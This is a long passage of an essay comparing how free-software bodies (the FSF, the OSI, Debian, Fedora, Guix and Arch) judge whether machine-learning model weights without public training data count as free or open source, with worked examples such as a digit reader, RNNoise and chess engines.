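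Mozc needs its data to work and is still in main. A new version dated 26 September 2026 needed a review because it added a binary package, and the DFSG Team accepted it about a day after the upload. On the review page, Debian's *mozc 3.33.6133+ds1-0.1* (2026), the reviewer lists seven problems to fix in a later upload. Five are about licensing, including the wrong licence text for the dictionary and missing credit for the artist who adapted some icons. None of the seven problems involves the training data that Google has kept private.

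## What the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative require

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) announced a rule in October 2024 under which mozc would not be fully free, because Google keeps the training data private. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a more lenient definition the same month. A developer can meet it without publishing data that nobody may lawfully share, but must describe that data in detail and supply the training program. Zhou's rationale for the 2025 resolution cites the work of both organisations, although neither decides what enters Debian's archive. The FSF does decide which other distributions to endorse.

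### Four freedoms for the training data

The FSF defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. It says that studying and changing a program requires access to its source code.

According to the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024), a working group is deciding what would make a machine learning application free, and the FSF published a preliminary statement on 22 October. FOSS Force reports that, under the statement, an application is free only if users have the same four freedoms over its training data and the scripts that process it.

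For the digit reader, this would require giving users permission to change and republish the scans, as well as a website to download them from. Olmo seems to fail because its published corpus includes web pages without a free licence. Comma has a much better chance of passing if the licence labels on its training text are correct.

Zoë Kooyman, the FSF's executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, explained the FSF's thinking in 2025 at FOSDEM, a yearly free software conference. In *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, they told developers that the non-software parts of an application have no equivalent of source code, whereas Zhou argued that training data is source code. Kooyman and Siewicz argued that users should get everything they need to control their computing, such as training and testing data, the model's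 structure and starting values, the learning rate and the batch size.

This avoids much of the argument that Debian developers had about the preferred form for modification. Even if Mahinovs showed that most people adapt a language model from its weights, the FSF could still require the data because users also need to study the model. The drawback is that "everything they need" has no obvious limit. The digit reader's rejected scans would also help someone study the model, and the talk did not explain how to decide whether the author must supply them.

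Kooyman and Siewicz, the Free Software Foundation's speakers, also wanted users to be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just continue its training. Their reason was that, as far as they knew, further training can't remove a bias a model has already learned, though later in the talk they listed this as an open question. The unlearning experiments offer some support, because forgotten material often came back after brief retraining, but they mostly tested knowledge and memorised text. Retraining from scratch helps only if someone can find and correct the cause of the bias.

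The speakers objected to designing a rule around large language models. They said that the training data for many other kinds of model is manageable, and that people call free training data almost impossible because they are thinking of language models. RNNoise supports the speakers' point about other models, since its developers retrained it on public recordings.

### Private data and moral excuses

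In its October statement, the FSF accepts that some developers may have valid moral reasons for withholding training data, such as protecting patients' medical records. According to the abstract for the FOSDEM talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*, there could also be ethical reasons for an application to remain nonfree. Such an application is still nonfree, but the FSF is asking whether people may be justified in using it anyway.

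At FOSDEM, the speakers described a socially useful system that learned from private information and, because of its purpose, could not have been trained on open data alone. An audience member suggested the example of a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, whose training set nobody should distribute. The speakers agreed that using a nonfree system might be morally justifiable in such cases, but said they were still considering the question. They refused to add a category for "almost free" systems, partly because a strict rule might push developers to find ways of training without private data.

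It seems right to separate whether a model is free from whether someone may use it. That distinction helps a hospital that wants a tumour detector, but it doesn't help a distribution that wants FSF endorsement, because the FSDG make no exception for nonfree practical works that people have good reasons to use.

Siewicz suggested another possible description, "free but trapped". The FSF once used it for programs that were free themselves but needed the nonfree Java platform to run. Once developers had written a free Java, those programs were no longer trapped. The comparison fits models poorly, because a substitute for the patients' scans would produce different weights. Using the description would also mean calling a model free without its data, which the October statement rules out.

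### The FSF's position in 2026

Kooyman and Siewicz set no deadline for the final criteria but said finishing them wouldn't take years. Twenty-two months later, the Free Software Foundation (FSF) does not appear to have published them. The December issue of the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) does not list them in its contents. The *Machine Learning Team* page in the Free Software Directory, the FSF's catalogue of free programs, describes the work as still in progress.

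The directory's editors evaluate only the software in a machine learning application. They could list the digit reader's C program without judging the weights, so a listing does not mean the FSF considers a model free.

Two statements from 2026 show what the FSF expects in practice. In March it responded to the settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the court's fair use ruling left the legality of Anthropic's book downloads to be decided at trial, and that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement fund instead of going to trial. The FSF received a notice because it holds a copyright in *Free as in Freedom*, a book about its founder, Richard Stallman. The GNU Free Documentation License allows anyone to copy the book.

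The FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training configuration settings and the source code. It said that if it took part in a copyright lawsuit and found its licence violated, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". Slashdot's headline, *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*, presents this conditional remark as a threat.

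The demand shows that the FSF wants the training data for the largest language models too, but Anthropic could hardly comply in full. Its training data included other people's books, and the FSF's permission to share one book doesn't cover the others. The fair use ruling also weakens the FSF's legal position, because if Anthropic needed no permission to train on the book, the book's licence conditions may not apply to the model.

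The second statement, from April, rejects licences that restrict what people may do with a model. The OSI's definition rules them out as well.

### Data information, code and parameters

The Open Source Initiative starts its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) from four freedoms that it takes from the FSF's definition of free software. To exercise them, users need the preferred form for making modifications, which for a machine learning system must include:

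- data information, detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"
- code, meaning "the complete source code used to train and run the system", with the scripts that processed and filtered the data
- parameters, such as the weights

The data information must describe all the training data, including data the developer can't share. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. The developer must also list any data that is publicly available or that a third party supplies, and say where to get it, though some of it may cost money.

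The code must have an OSI-approved licence. For the other two elements, the OSI asks for approved "terms", because it takes no position on whether copyright protects weights. The OSI mentions intermediate checkpoints and the training program's saved state only as examples of what a developer might include.

These requirements also apply to anyone who publishes only a weights file and calls it "Open Source weights". The OSI is therefore stricter than Mahinovs or Hartman, who both thought a language model's weights could themselves be the preferred form. A ToxicCandy model can meet the definition only if its author publishes the training program and explains the data.

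How much the definition requires depends largely on the phrase "substantially equivalent", which the OSI doesn't define. It can't mean identical bits if the data is private, so it most plausibly means similar performance, though two models with matching test scores can behave differently on other inputs. The definition also doesn't require anyone to try building the equivalent system. gnubg's developers could have described their data and code well without anyone noticing that the code no longer ran.

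### Why the OSI accepts unshareable data

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts AI systems with the Linux kernel. The kernel's source code is written in a form that other developers can read and change, and they can reliably rebuild the binary from it. An AI system acquires its behaviour during training, which even its creators struggle to repeat. The OSI concludes that training data isn't source code. The Free Software Foundation agrees, but still requires the training data.

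The Free Software Foundation and the OSI differ because the OSI gives more weight to how practitioners modify a model. While drafting its definition, the OSI asked volunteers to analyse AI systems, and they suggested that the training and data-processing code mattered more for modification than the data did. This fits the experiments in which researchers changed the tokenizers and context windows of models whose data they had never seen. But those researchers generally didn't need the developer's training program either, so current practice alone can't explain why the OSI requires it.

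The OSI's better reason is that people should be able to fork a system, or develop their own version independently. Its definition for ordinary software doesn't require compilers because they are standardised, whereas training code varies from model to model. This difference addresses the weakness in Zhou's analogy between a training program and gcc.

The OSI's reasons for accepting private data are mostly legal and ethical. It wants open source AI to exist in medicine. It also notes that a law may allow developers to train on a work but not republish it, that the public domain differs between countries, and that communities protect Indigenous knowledge in ways that don't fit ordinary licences. It believes that requiring developers to release all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

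The niche has grown, since Comma and RNNoise show what developers can do with open data, but the argument still holds for tumour detectors. It explains why the OSI would like the label to cover such models, but it doesn't show that their users have the freedoms the label implies. Allbery's suspicion of conveniently permissive conclusions applies here too.

The OSI divides training data into four classes:

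| Class | Meaning | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Others can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable and nonpublic | The developer can't share it, for reasons that can be explained | Describe it in detail |

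The first row goes further than the definition. The OSI's answers include "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, but the definition requires only descriptions and lists. A developer who owns all the scans but chooses to keep them private could satisfy the definition's wording and still break the rule in the answers.

The OSI's latest explanation supports the looser reading. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (16 September 2026), Katie Steen-James writes that developers of open source AI release either the training data or a detailed account of how they built it. She doesn't say that this choice depends on whether they could lawfully share the data.

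### Which models pass

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition before the OSI released it. Five passed: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences or terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable terms, or both.

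The OSI stresses that these results "are not certifications of any kind". It reviews legal documents but not individual systems, just as it approves software licences without inspecting programs. A Debian reviewer couldn't look up a new model on an official list, so they would have to judge its data description themselves.

The definition excludes most popular open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none came with the data information the OSI requires. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an approved licence, but warns that this doesn't mean they meet the definition.

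### Licences that restrict use

BLOOM's problem was its licence. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the BigScience project created the first OpenRAIL licence for models (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License) and applied it to BLOOM. People may use the model and distribute versions of it, but the licence lists uses that are forbidden. The licensors wanted broad access but worried about what the model could do and where it was unreliable.

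*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) cites a study in which the share of models under such licences grew from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022.

In April 2026 the FSF called "Responsible AI" licences nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical* quotes its reasons. The licences typically restrict uses such as surveillance and crime prediction, but they don't require developers to supply the training inputs, settings, trained model or source code, so a company could hide all of these and still call its licence responsible. The FSF also argued that restrictions keep people from using a program for the common good. It preferred to address injustice through strong copyleft licences and government and community support for tools that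 respect freedom.

These licences are nonfree because they don't let users run the model for any purpose they choose. The complaint about missing materials is fair, but the FSF would still object to a licence that forbade surveillance even if the developer published every training document. At FOSDEM, someone asked whether the criteria would cover environmental damage. The answer was that they could no longer call the result free if they added a restriction, even one the speakers personally supported.

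People who put preventing harm first may reasonably reject that principle, but a distribution that follows the DFSG, the FSDG or the OSI's definition has already accepted it. A digit-recognition model whose licence bars the police from using it fails all three, even if the package includes all 60,000 training scans.

### Objections to the OSI's definition

The definition is strict, but people who want the data itself are still not satisfied. In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant wrote that collecting and curating the dataset seems to be most of the work on many models. Outsiders can't contribute to that work if they can't see the dataset.

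The OSI answers that outsiders can fork a system using the same information as its original developers, for instance by removing the private data and retraining on the public part. Outsiders do have the same code and public data, but they would have to collect their own data to replace the private part. If all the original data is private, they would have none of it to retrain on.

Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, set a higher standard than the OSI's for AI programming assistants. It convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft announced GitHub Copilot, one such assistant. The committee's conclusions, published on 25 October 2024 in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), call for free licences on the code and weights, and for training data that the developer identifies and makes public. An assistant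 trained on a company's private repositories could meet the OSI's definition but not the Conservancy's standard. The Conservancy presents its standard as an aspiration. The standard is easier to meet for programming than for medicine because so much free code is already public.

Debian developers criticised the OSI's draft before its release. Debian acknowledges in the rationale published with Zhou's resolution that some of the models the resolution would bar from main may comply with OSAID 1.0. The OSI has a good reply, because it describes its requirements as a baseline and expects others to add to them, naming the FSDG as an example. Debian could therefore reject a model that the OSI considers open source without either being inconsistent. This would still confuse people, since the OSI's original definition was based on the DFSG.

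The OSI's reply about reproducibility is weaker. The OSI argues that its software definition made reproducible builds possible without requiring them, and that the data information does the same for AI. But while anyone with a program's source code can work on making its build reproducible, nobody outside a hospital can reproduce a model trained on its private scans, however good the description of the data is.

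The same limit applies to auditing. The OSI says a detailed description of the training data lets users understand a system's biases. Users can learn from it that every scan came from one hospital, but they can't learn about mislabelled scans or poisoned documents that the developer never noticed.

Steen-James's September post gives an example that fits the FSF's rule better than the OSI's. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it, which she credits to Olmo's release as open source AI. But they used the full training dataset and the checkpoints, and a developer can meet the OSI's definition without publishing either.

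Other critics think a single definition is the wrong approach. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the OSI's definition "did not gain support" and favours measuring the openness of each component separately, as the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework does. OpenUK, a British open technology organisation, is not a neutral judge, since it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, which fails the definition. The OSI also publishes a list of endorsers, so "did not gain support" is too sweeping. Component ratings would help users compare models, but a Debian reviewer would still have to decide whether each package belongs in main.

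The OSI seems to regard the question as partly open. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes its plan to use a research fellowship to build consensus on what the open source label means for AI. The fellow, Gabriel Toscano, has since given a conference talk on the state of open source AI, which the OSI announced on 1 December in *ATO 2026* (2026).

### A model with private data under both rules

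Suppose a clinic trains the digit reader on 60,000 digits cropped from its patients' forms. The patients agreed to the training but not to publication of their digits. The clinic releases the weights, the cleaning script, the training program and the inference program under the MIT licence. It also publishes a freely reusable report on how many patients wrote the digits, which forms and scanners it used, how staff labelled the images and which images the script discarded.

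The weights and code meet the OSI's requirements. The clinic cannot share the scans, so it only has to describe them. Another clinic could follow the report, crop 60,000 digits from its own forms and run the same program. If the resulting network reads about as many test digits correctly as the original, the description is adequate and the model should count as open source AI.

Under the FSF's rule the model is nonfree, because users can't study the scans, correct a label or retrain on the corrected set. The moral excuse probably doesn't apply, because the model could be trained on digits written by volunteers instead of patients. The excuse would be much stronger for a tumour detector, but that model would still be nonfree.

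Changing one fact about the clinic's model changes some of the results:

| Change | Wording of OSAID | OSI's published answers | FSF's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: patients refused publication | Passes | Passes | Nonfree |
| The clinic may publish the scans but prefers not to | Apparently passes | Fails | Nonfree |
| A company sells the scans to anyone who pays | Passes if the clinic says where to buy them | Passes on the same condition | Nonfree, unless buyers may change and share them |
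| The clinic publishes the scans under a free licence | Passes | Passes | Free |
| The licence on the weights forbids police use | Fails | Fails | Nonfree |

The clinic could satisfy both organisations by asking volunteers for new digits, retraining the network and publishing everything. Someone outside the clinic could do the same, because the OSI's definition requires the clinic to publish its training program and explain its labelling. With an ordinary open-weight model, an outsider would have to write the training program first.

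## How Fedora, Guix and other distributions treat weights

Fedora, a general-purpose distribution backed by Red Hat, would check the licence on the weights, and MIT is acceptable. It would not ask the clinic for its patients' scans or the report describing them. Guix, which follows the FSDG, has packaged several neural networks but has not agreed on whether the guidelines allow them. Arch Linux excludes large generative models because they take up space and go out of date.

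### Weights as content in Fedora

Fedora sorts everything it distributes into code, documentation, content, fonts and firmware, and applies its strictest licence rules to code. Content is whatever doesn't clearly belong to the other four groups. The examples in Fedora's *License Approval* include images, audio, game data and "checkpoints or comparable machine learning model files containing trained parameters".

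A content licence must meet the same standard as a code licence, except that it may restrict or forbid modification and may omit patent rights. The content standard does not require training data, and a reviewer only has to check the licence on the file, so the question of whether weights are the preferred form for modification does not arise.

Fedora could therefore ship weights that nobody is allowed to fine-tune, even though Mahinovs and Hartman defended treating weights as source because people modify them. Fedora describes the content category as a pragmatic judgement, since free software sometimes needs non-free material to be fully useful. It is also more willing to treat something as content if copyright protects it weakly or not at all, which may be true of weights. Fedora still does not accept licences that forbid commercial use, and it has rejected Meta's LLaMA licence.

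The rule came out of work on PyTorch. Fedora's machine learning group was leaving pretrained weights out of its packages because of lawsuits over AI and copyright. kaitlynabdo asked the engineering committee for guidance in the ticket *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*. The committee closed the ticket and sent the group to the legal mailing list. But one member remembered that Red Hat's lawyers had already told the group privately that this was a policy question for the committee.

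Tim Flink put four questions to Fedora's legal list in February 2024, and Red Hat's Richard Fontana had answered them all by 1 March. Under his answers, weights count as content, and Fedora may package them under any licence it accepts for content, though Fontana wanted some extra legal review of the first few cases. Packagers needn't check the training data, because checking it would be "highly impractical". A program may also download weights when someone first uses it.

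Fontana had wondered whether the engineering committee would prefer to treat weights as analogous to object code, even if they weren't "code" for licensing purposes. The committee apparently didn't want to take a position. Fontana also said that including weights in a distribution doesn't imply they are open source, just as including firmware doesn't, and that a distribution containing either can't reasonably claim to be entirely free software. This defends the rule but doesn't resolve the question of source.

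Ben Beasley, who helps maintain the package for the chess engine Stockfish, offered it as a test case for the classification. The build compiles two networks into the program, both under CC0, a public-domain dedication. Fedora no longer accepts CC0 for code because it withholds patent rights, but still accepts it for content. The networks therefore meet the ordinary rule only because Fedora doesn't count them as code.

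Beasley noted that developers have long compiled graphics and sounds into programs, so the networks could still count as content. This reasoning fits Fedora's licence categories but doesn't settle whether the engine's GPL licence covers the networks.

Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* covers how contributors use AI tools and does not affect which weights Fedora may ship.

### Guix's argument about training data

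Guix can't copy Fedora's solution without departing from the FSDG, which require source for functional data such as a speech recogniser's weights. Guix also builds its packages from source, so if training data counts as a network's source, Guix would normally train the network itself.

The problem first came up in June 2019, when Guillaume Le Vaillant submitted the Go engine Leela Zero to Guix. The engine couldn't run without a neural network, so Le Vaillant offered to include one, but Ludovic Courtès, the founder of Guix, wasn't sure that the FSDG allowed this (Le Vaillant and Courtès 2019). Guix accepted the engine without weights, and the package page directs users to another website for them.

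In April 2023 Nicolas Graves wanted to add Apache-licensed speech recognition models from the VOSK project to Guix. Prior wrote to the Free Software Foundation's licensing team because the FSDG offered little guidance (*Guidelines for pre-trained ML model weight binaries*, 2023). Three months later, Simon Tournier reported that Guix was still waiting for an answer. Tournier had asked the foundation the same question years earlier and received no reply.

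Tournier wanted Guix to judge weights by their licence alone and compared them to the human reference genomes that Guix already packages. Researchers computed those genomes from laboratory data, and nobody at Guix repeats the work. The comparison reasonably describes Guix's practice, but nobody can check a single weight the way a biologist can check a stretch of a genome against new sequencing.

Tournier also argued that retraining would not reveal that a model is biased. The image library python-pillow built identically every time while it contained a security hole, and only an expert's patch fixed it. Nathan Dehnel accepted that identical rebuilds aren't enough but still wanted the training data, because an outside expert could find a problem in it and warn everyone. Dehnel also thought Guix shouldn't give up a principle just because it was hard to apply at the time. In the 1980s most users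 couldn't easily compile their own programs or reproduce a binary, but the demand for source code proved useful once better tools appeared. Dehnel's case seems stronger, because Gensyn has since shown that a language model's training can be checked bit for bit.

Retraining would still be a practical problem for Guix. Dehnel suggested sharing the work among users, but another participant replied that Guix couldn't yet use the tool distcc to spread ordinary compilation across machines, let alone use remote GPUs.

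The developer zamfofex proposed a more practical test. Users should be able to produce their own networks with free software, on hardware they own, in a few minutes to a few weeks. They could start from an existing network. The digit reader would pass even if its author kept the scans private, because a user could label new ones. The test protects users who want to change a model, but it doesn't help them discover what is wrong with the one they have. Vagrant Cascadian gave the example of face recognition models that work poorly on people with darker skin, and argued that source code at least lets users look for such biases.

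Courtès considered neural networks a threat to user autonomy, but acknowledged that Guix had no guidelines for them and suggested deciding case by case. This was awkward because Guix already contained the chess engine Stockfish. When zamfofex submitted another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, one developer asked whether Guix should accept it or remove Stockfish. Tournier noted that requiring the training software, as a reviewer of Leela Zero had suggested, would also exclude GNU Backgammon.

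Guix accepted the new engine and its networks. The package file by zamfofex (2023) provides the engine without a network and defines separate packages for the trained networks, nine of which imitate human players at different skill levels. Guix downloads each network from upstream instead of training it, checks it against a recorded hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and copies it into place.

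Guix lists *lc0-t2*, one of the strongest of these networks when zamfofex packaged it, under GPL version 3 or later. A user who asks Guix for its source gets the same weights file. Anyone who considers the training data the source can at least look for it in the Leela project's open collection.

None of this became a general rule. In March 2025, a user asked on Guix's IRC channel how to package structural biology tools whose weights come separately. Someone replied with a link to the 2023 discussion and warned that it had probably not reached a consensus (*IRC channel logs*, 2025).

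### The withdrawn Guix rule

In May 2026, Courtès's *Standing up for human crafting* proposed a draft rule for Guix as part of a broader pledge against generative AI. The rule would count all of a network's training data as Corresponding Source and exclude software if that data was unavailable or if recomputing the weights was "infeasible". Existing packages that failed these requirements would go through Guix's normal removal process.

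Courtès said that GNU Backgammon could stay because it could recompute its weights, but that LibreTranslate, a translation program, would be excluded because it downloads models for local use. He may have been optimistic about GNU Backgammon, since Zacchiroli had been unable to run its old training code a year earlier, though someone could have repaired it since. The LibreTranslate example shows that the rule would also apply to programs that contain no weights themselves.

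Leela Zero could have failed on both counts. Its users have to download a network, and recomputing the weights of AlphaGo Zero, the system it imitates, would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, according to an estimate in Debian's package description. The draft didn't specify whose hardware should be used to judge what was feasible.

The pledge dealt mainly with how people write code for Guix, and its justification focused mostly on companies' use of generative AI. Someone could support the training-data rule and oppose the rest, or the reverse. Tournier (2026) posted a reworded pledge in June that kept limits on AI-assisted contributions but dropped the clause on neural networks. Guix's official list now marks Courtès's proposal as withdrawn, so its training-data rule never took effect.

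A separate community project, Bechamel Guix, forbids packages that interact with language models. That rule concerns what a program does, so publishing a model's training data would not make such a package acceptable.

### Arch's practical objection

Arch developers package proprietary programs such as TeamSpeak when they have permission to redistribute them, so missing training data doesn't prevent them from packaging a model's weights.

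In November 2024, *Let's drop ollama-gemma2-2b and forbid GenAI models* (Haase, 2024) proposed removing a small Google language model from Arch's official packages and keeping other generative models out "for the time being". Haase argued that such models are large and become outdated every other week, and that packaged download tools would serve users better because they could fetch current models quickly from specialised hosts. None of the other four participants objected, and Haase removed the model.

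Haase explicitly exempted models such as RNNoise, which are small, rarely change and support other packaged programs. These criteria are a sensible way to manage storage, but they don't depend on whether a model is free. Arch would exclude a language model trained entirely on free text but accept a noise filter trained on secret data.

### Downloading weights on first use

A distribution that doesn't want to ship weights can package the inference program alone. When the program first needs the weights, it looks for them in a local folder and downloads them from a built-in web address if they aren't there. Later runs use the saved copy.

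Flink's example was torchvision, a library of image-recognition models for PyTorch. One line of a user's program can download a particular model's weights, with only a log message to show that it happened. Fedora could not include some of these weights, because the licence for the ones Flink cited forbids commercial use and others had no explicit licence.

Fedora's packaging guidelines prohibit software that needs to download code to be useful, even if Fedora could have packaged that code. Another participant in the Fedora thread pointed out that the guidelines don't mention content, so classifying weights as content also permits software to download them. Firefox in Fedora already downloads its translation models.

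Hours after approving such downloads, Fontana raised a concern that a package could use them to get around Fedora's licensing policy. Neal Gompa, a member of the engineering committee, suggested asking the user first, as Fedora does when its debugger wants to fetch extra files. A prompt that showed the licence would be a clear improvement, because users could refuse weights whose terms they don't accept.

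Debian puts programs that depend on something outside main in its contrib area, which at least alerts users to the dependency. The FSDG are stricter and forbid distributions from steering users towards nonfree information for practical use. If Guix considered a model nonfree, leaving it out of the package but building its address into the program would still break this rule.

A developer complained in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* that downloads fail offline. They may also give users different models. Le Vaillant thought Leela Zero's recommended network changed daily, so two people with identical packages could have engines that chose different moves.

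Security is also harder to manage. Guix's recorded hashes ensure that users get the exact network the packager chose, even if someone breaks into upstream's server. Flink didn't know whether the libraries in the Fedora examples checked their downloads. If a model turns out to have a backdoor, upstream can replace the file on its website, but people who already downloaded it will probably keep using the saved copy. A distribution that ships the weights can send everyone a corrected version through its usual updates.

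As a compromise for the VOSK models, Graves suggested marking the package so that Guix's servers don't offer a ready-made copy. Each user's computer then downloads the file from upstream and checks its hash. This saves Guix the storage and still ensures that every user gets the same version, but it doesn't help people who are offline or settle whether the weights have source.

### RNNoise in four distributions

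RNNoise is a useful comparison because Debian, Fedora, Guix and Arch have all had to deal with it. The last column of the table shows how each would treat a much larger model, a language model with Apache-licensed weights and private training data.

| Distribution | RNNoise | Main consideration | The language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Accepted into main in July 2026 | Packagers worried about the data; reviewers published no reason for accepting it | No settled rule; a reviewer could object to the missing source |
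| Fedora | Included by Fedora 40 | Licence | Acceptable |
| Guix | Patch submitted in 2020 and accepted | Licence, in practice | No settled rule |
| Arch | Exempted from the 2024 restriction | Small, stable and useful to other packages | Kept out |

Fedora and Guix both distributed RNNoise before upstream retrained it on public data. In the Prior thread, Jack Hill pointed out that Guix's copy had a BSD licence and came with training instructions. But some of the original data was unavailable, so Courtès's rule would have excluded that version. The retrained version could have passed if someone had shown that recomputing its weights was feasible.
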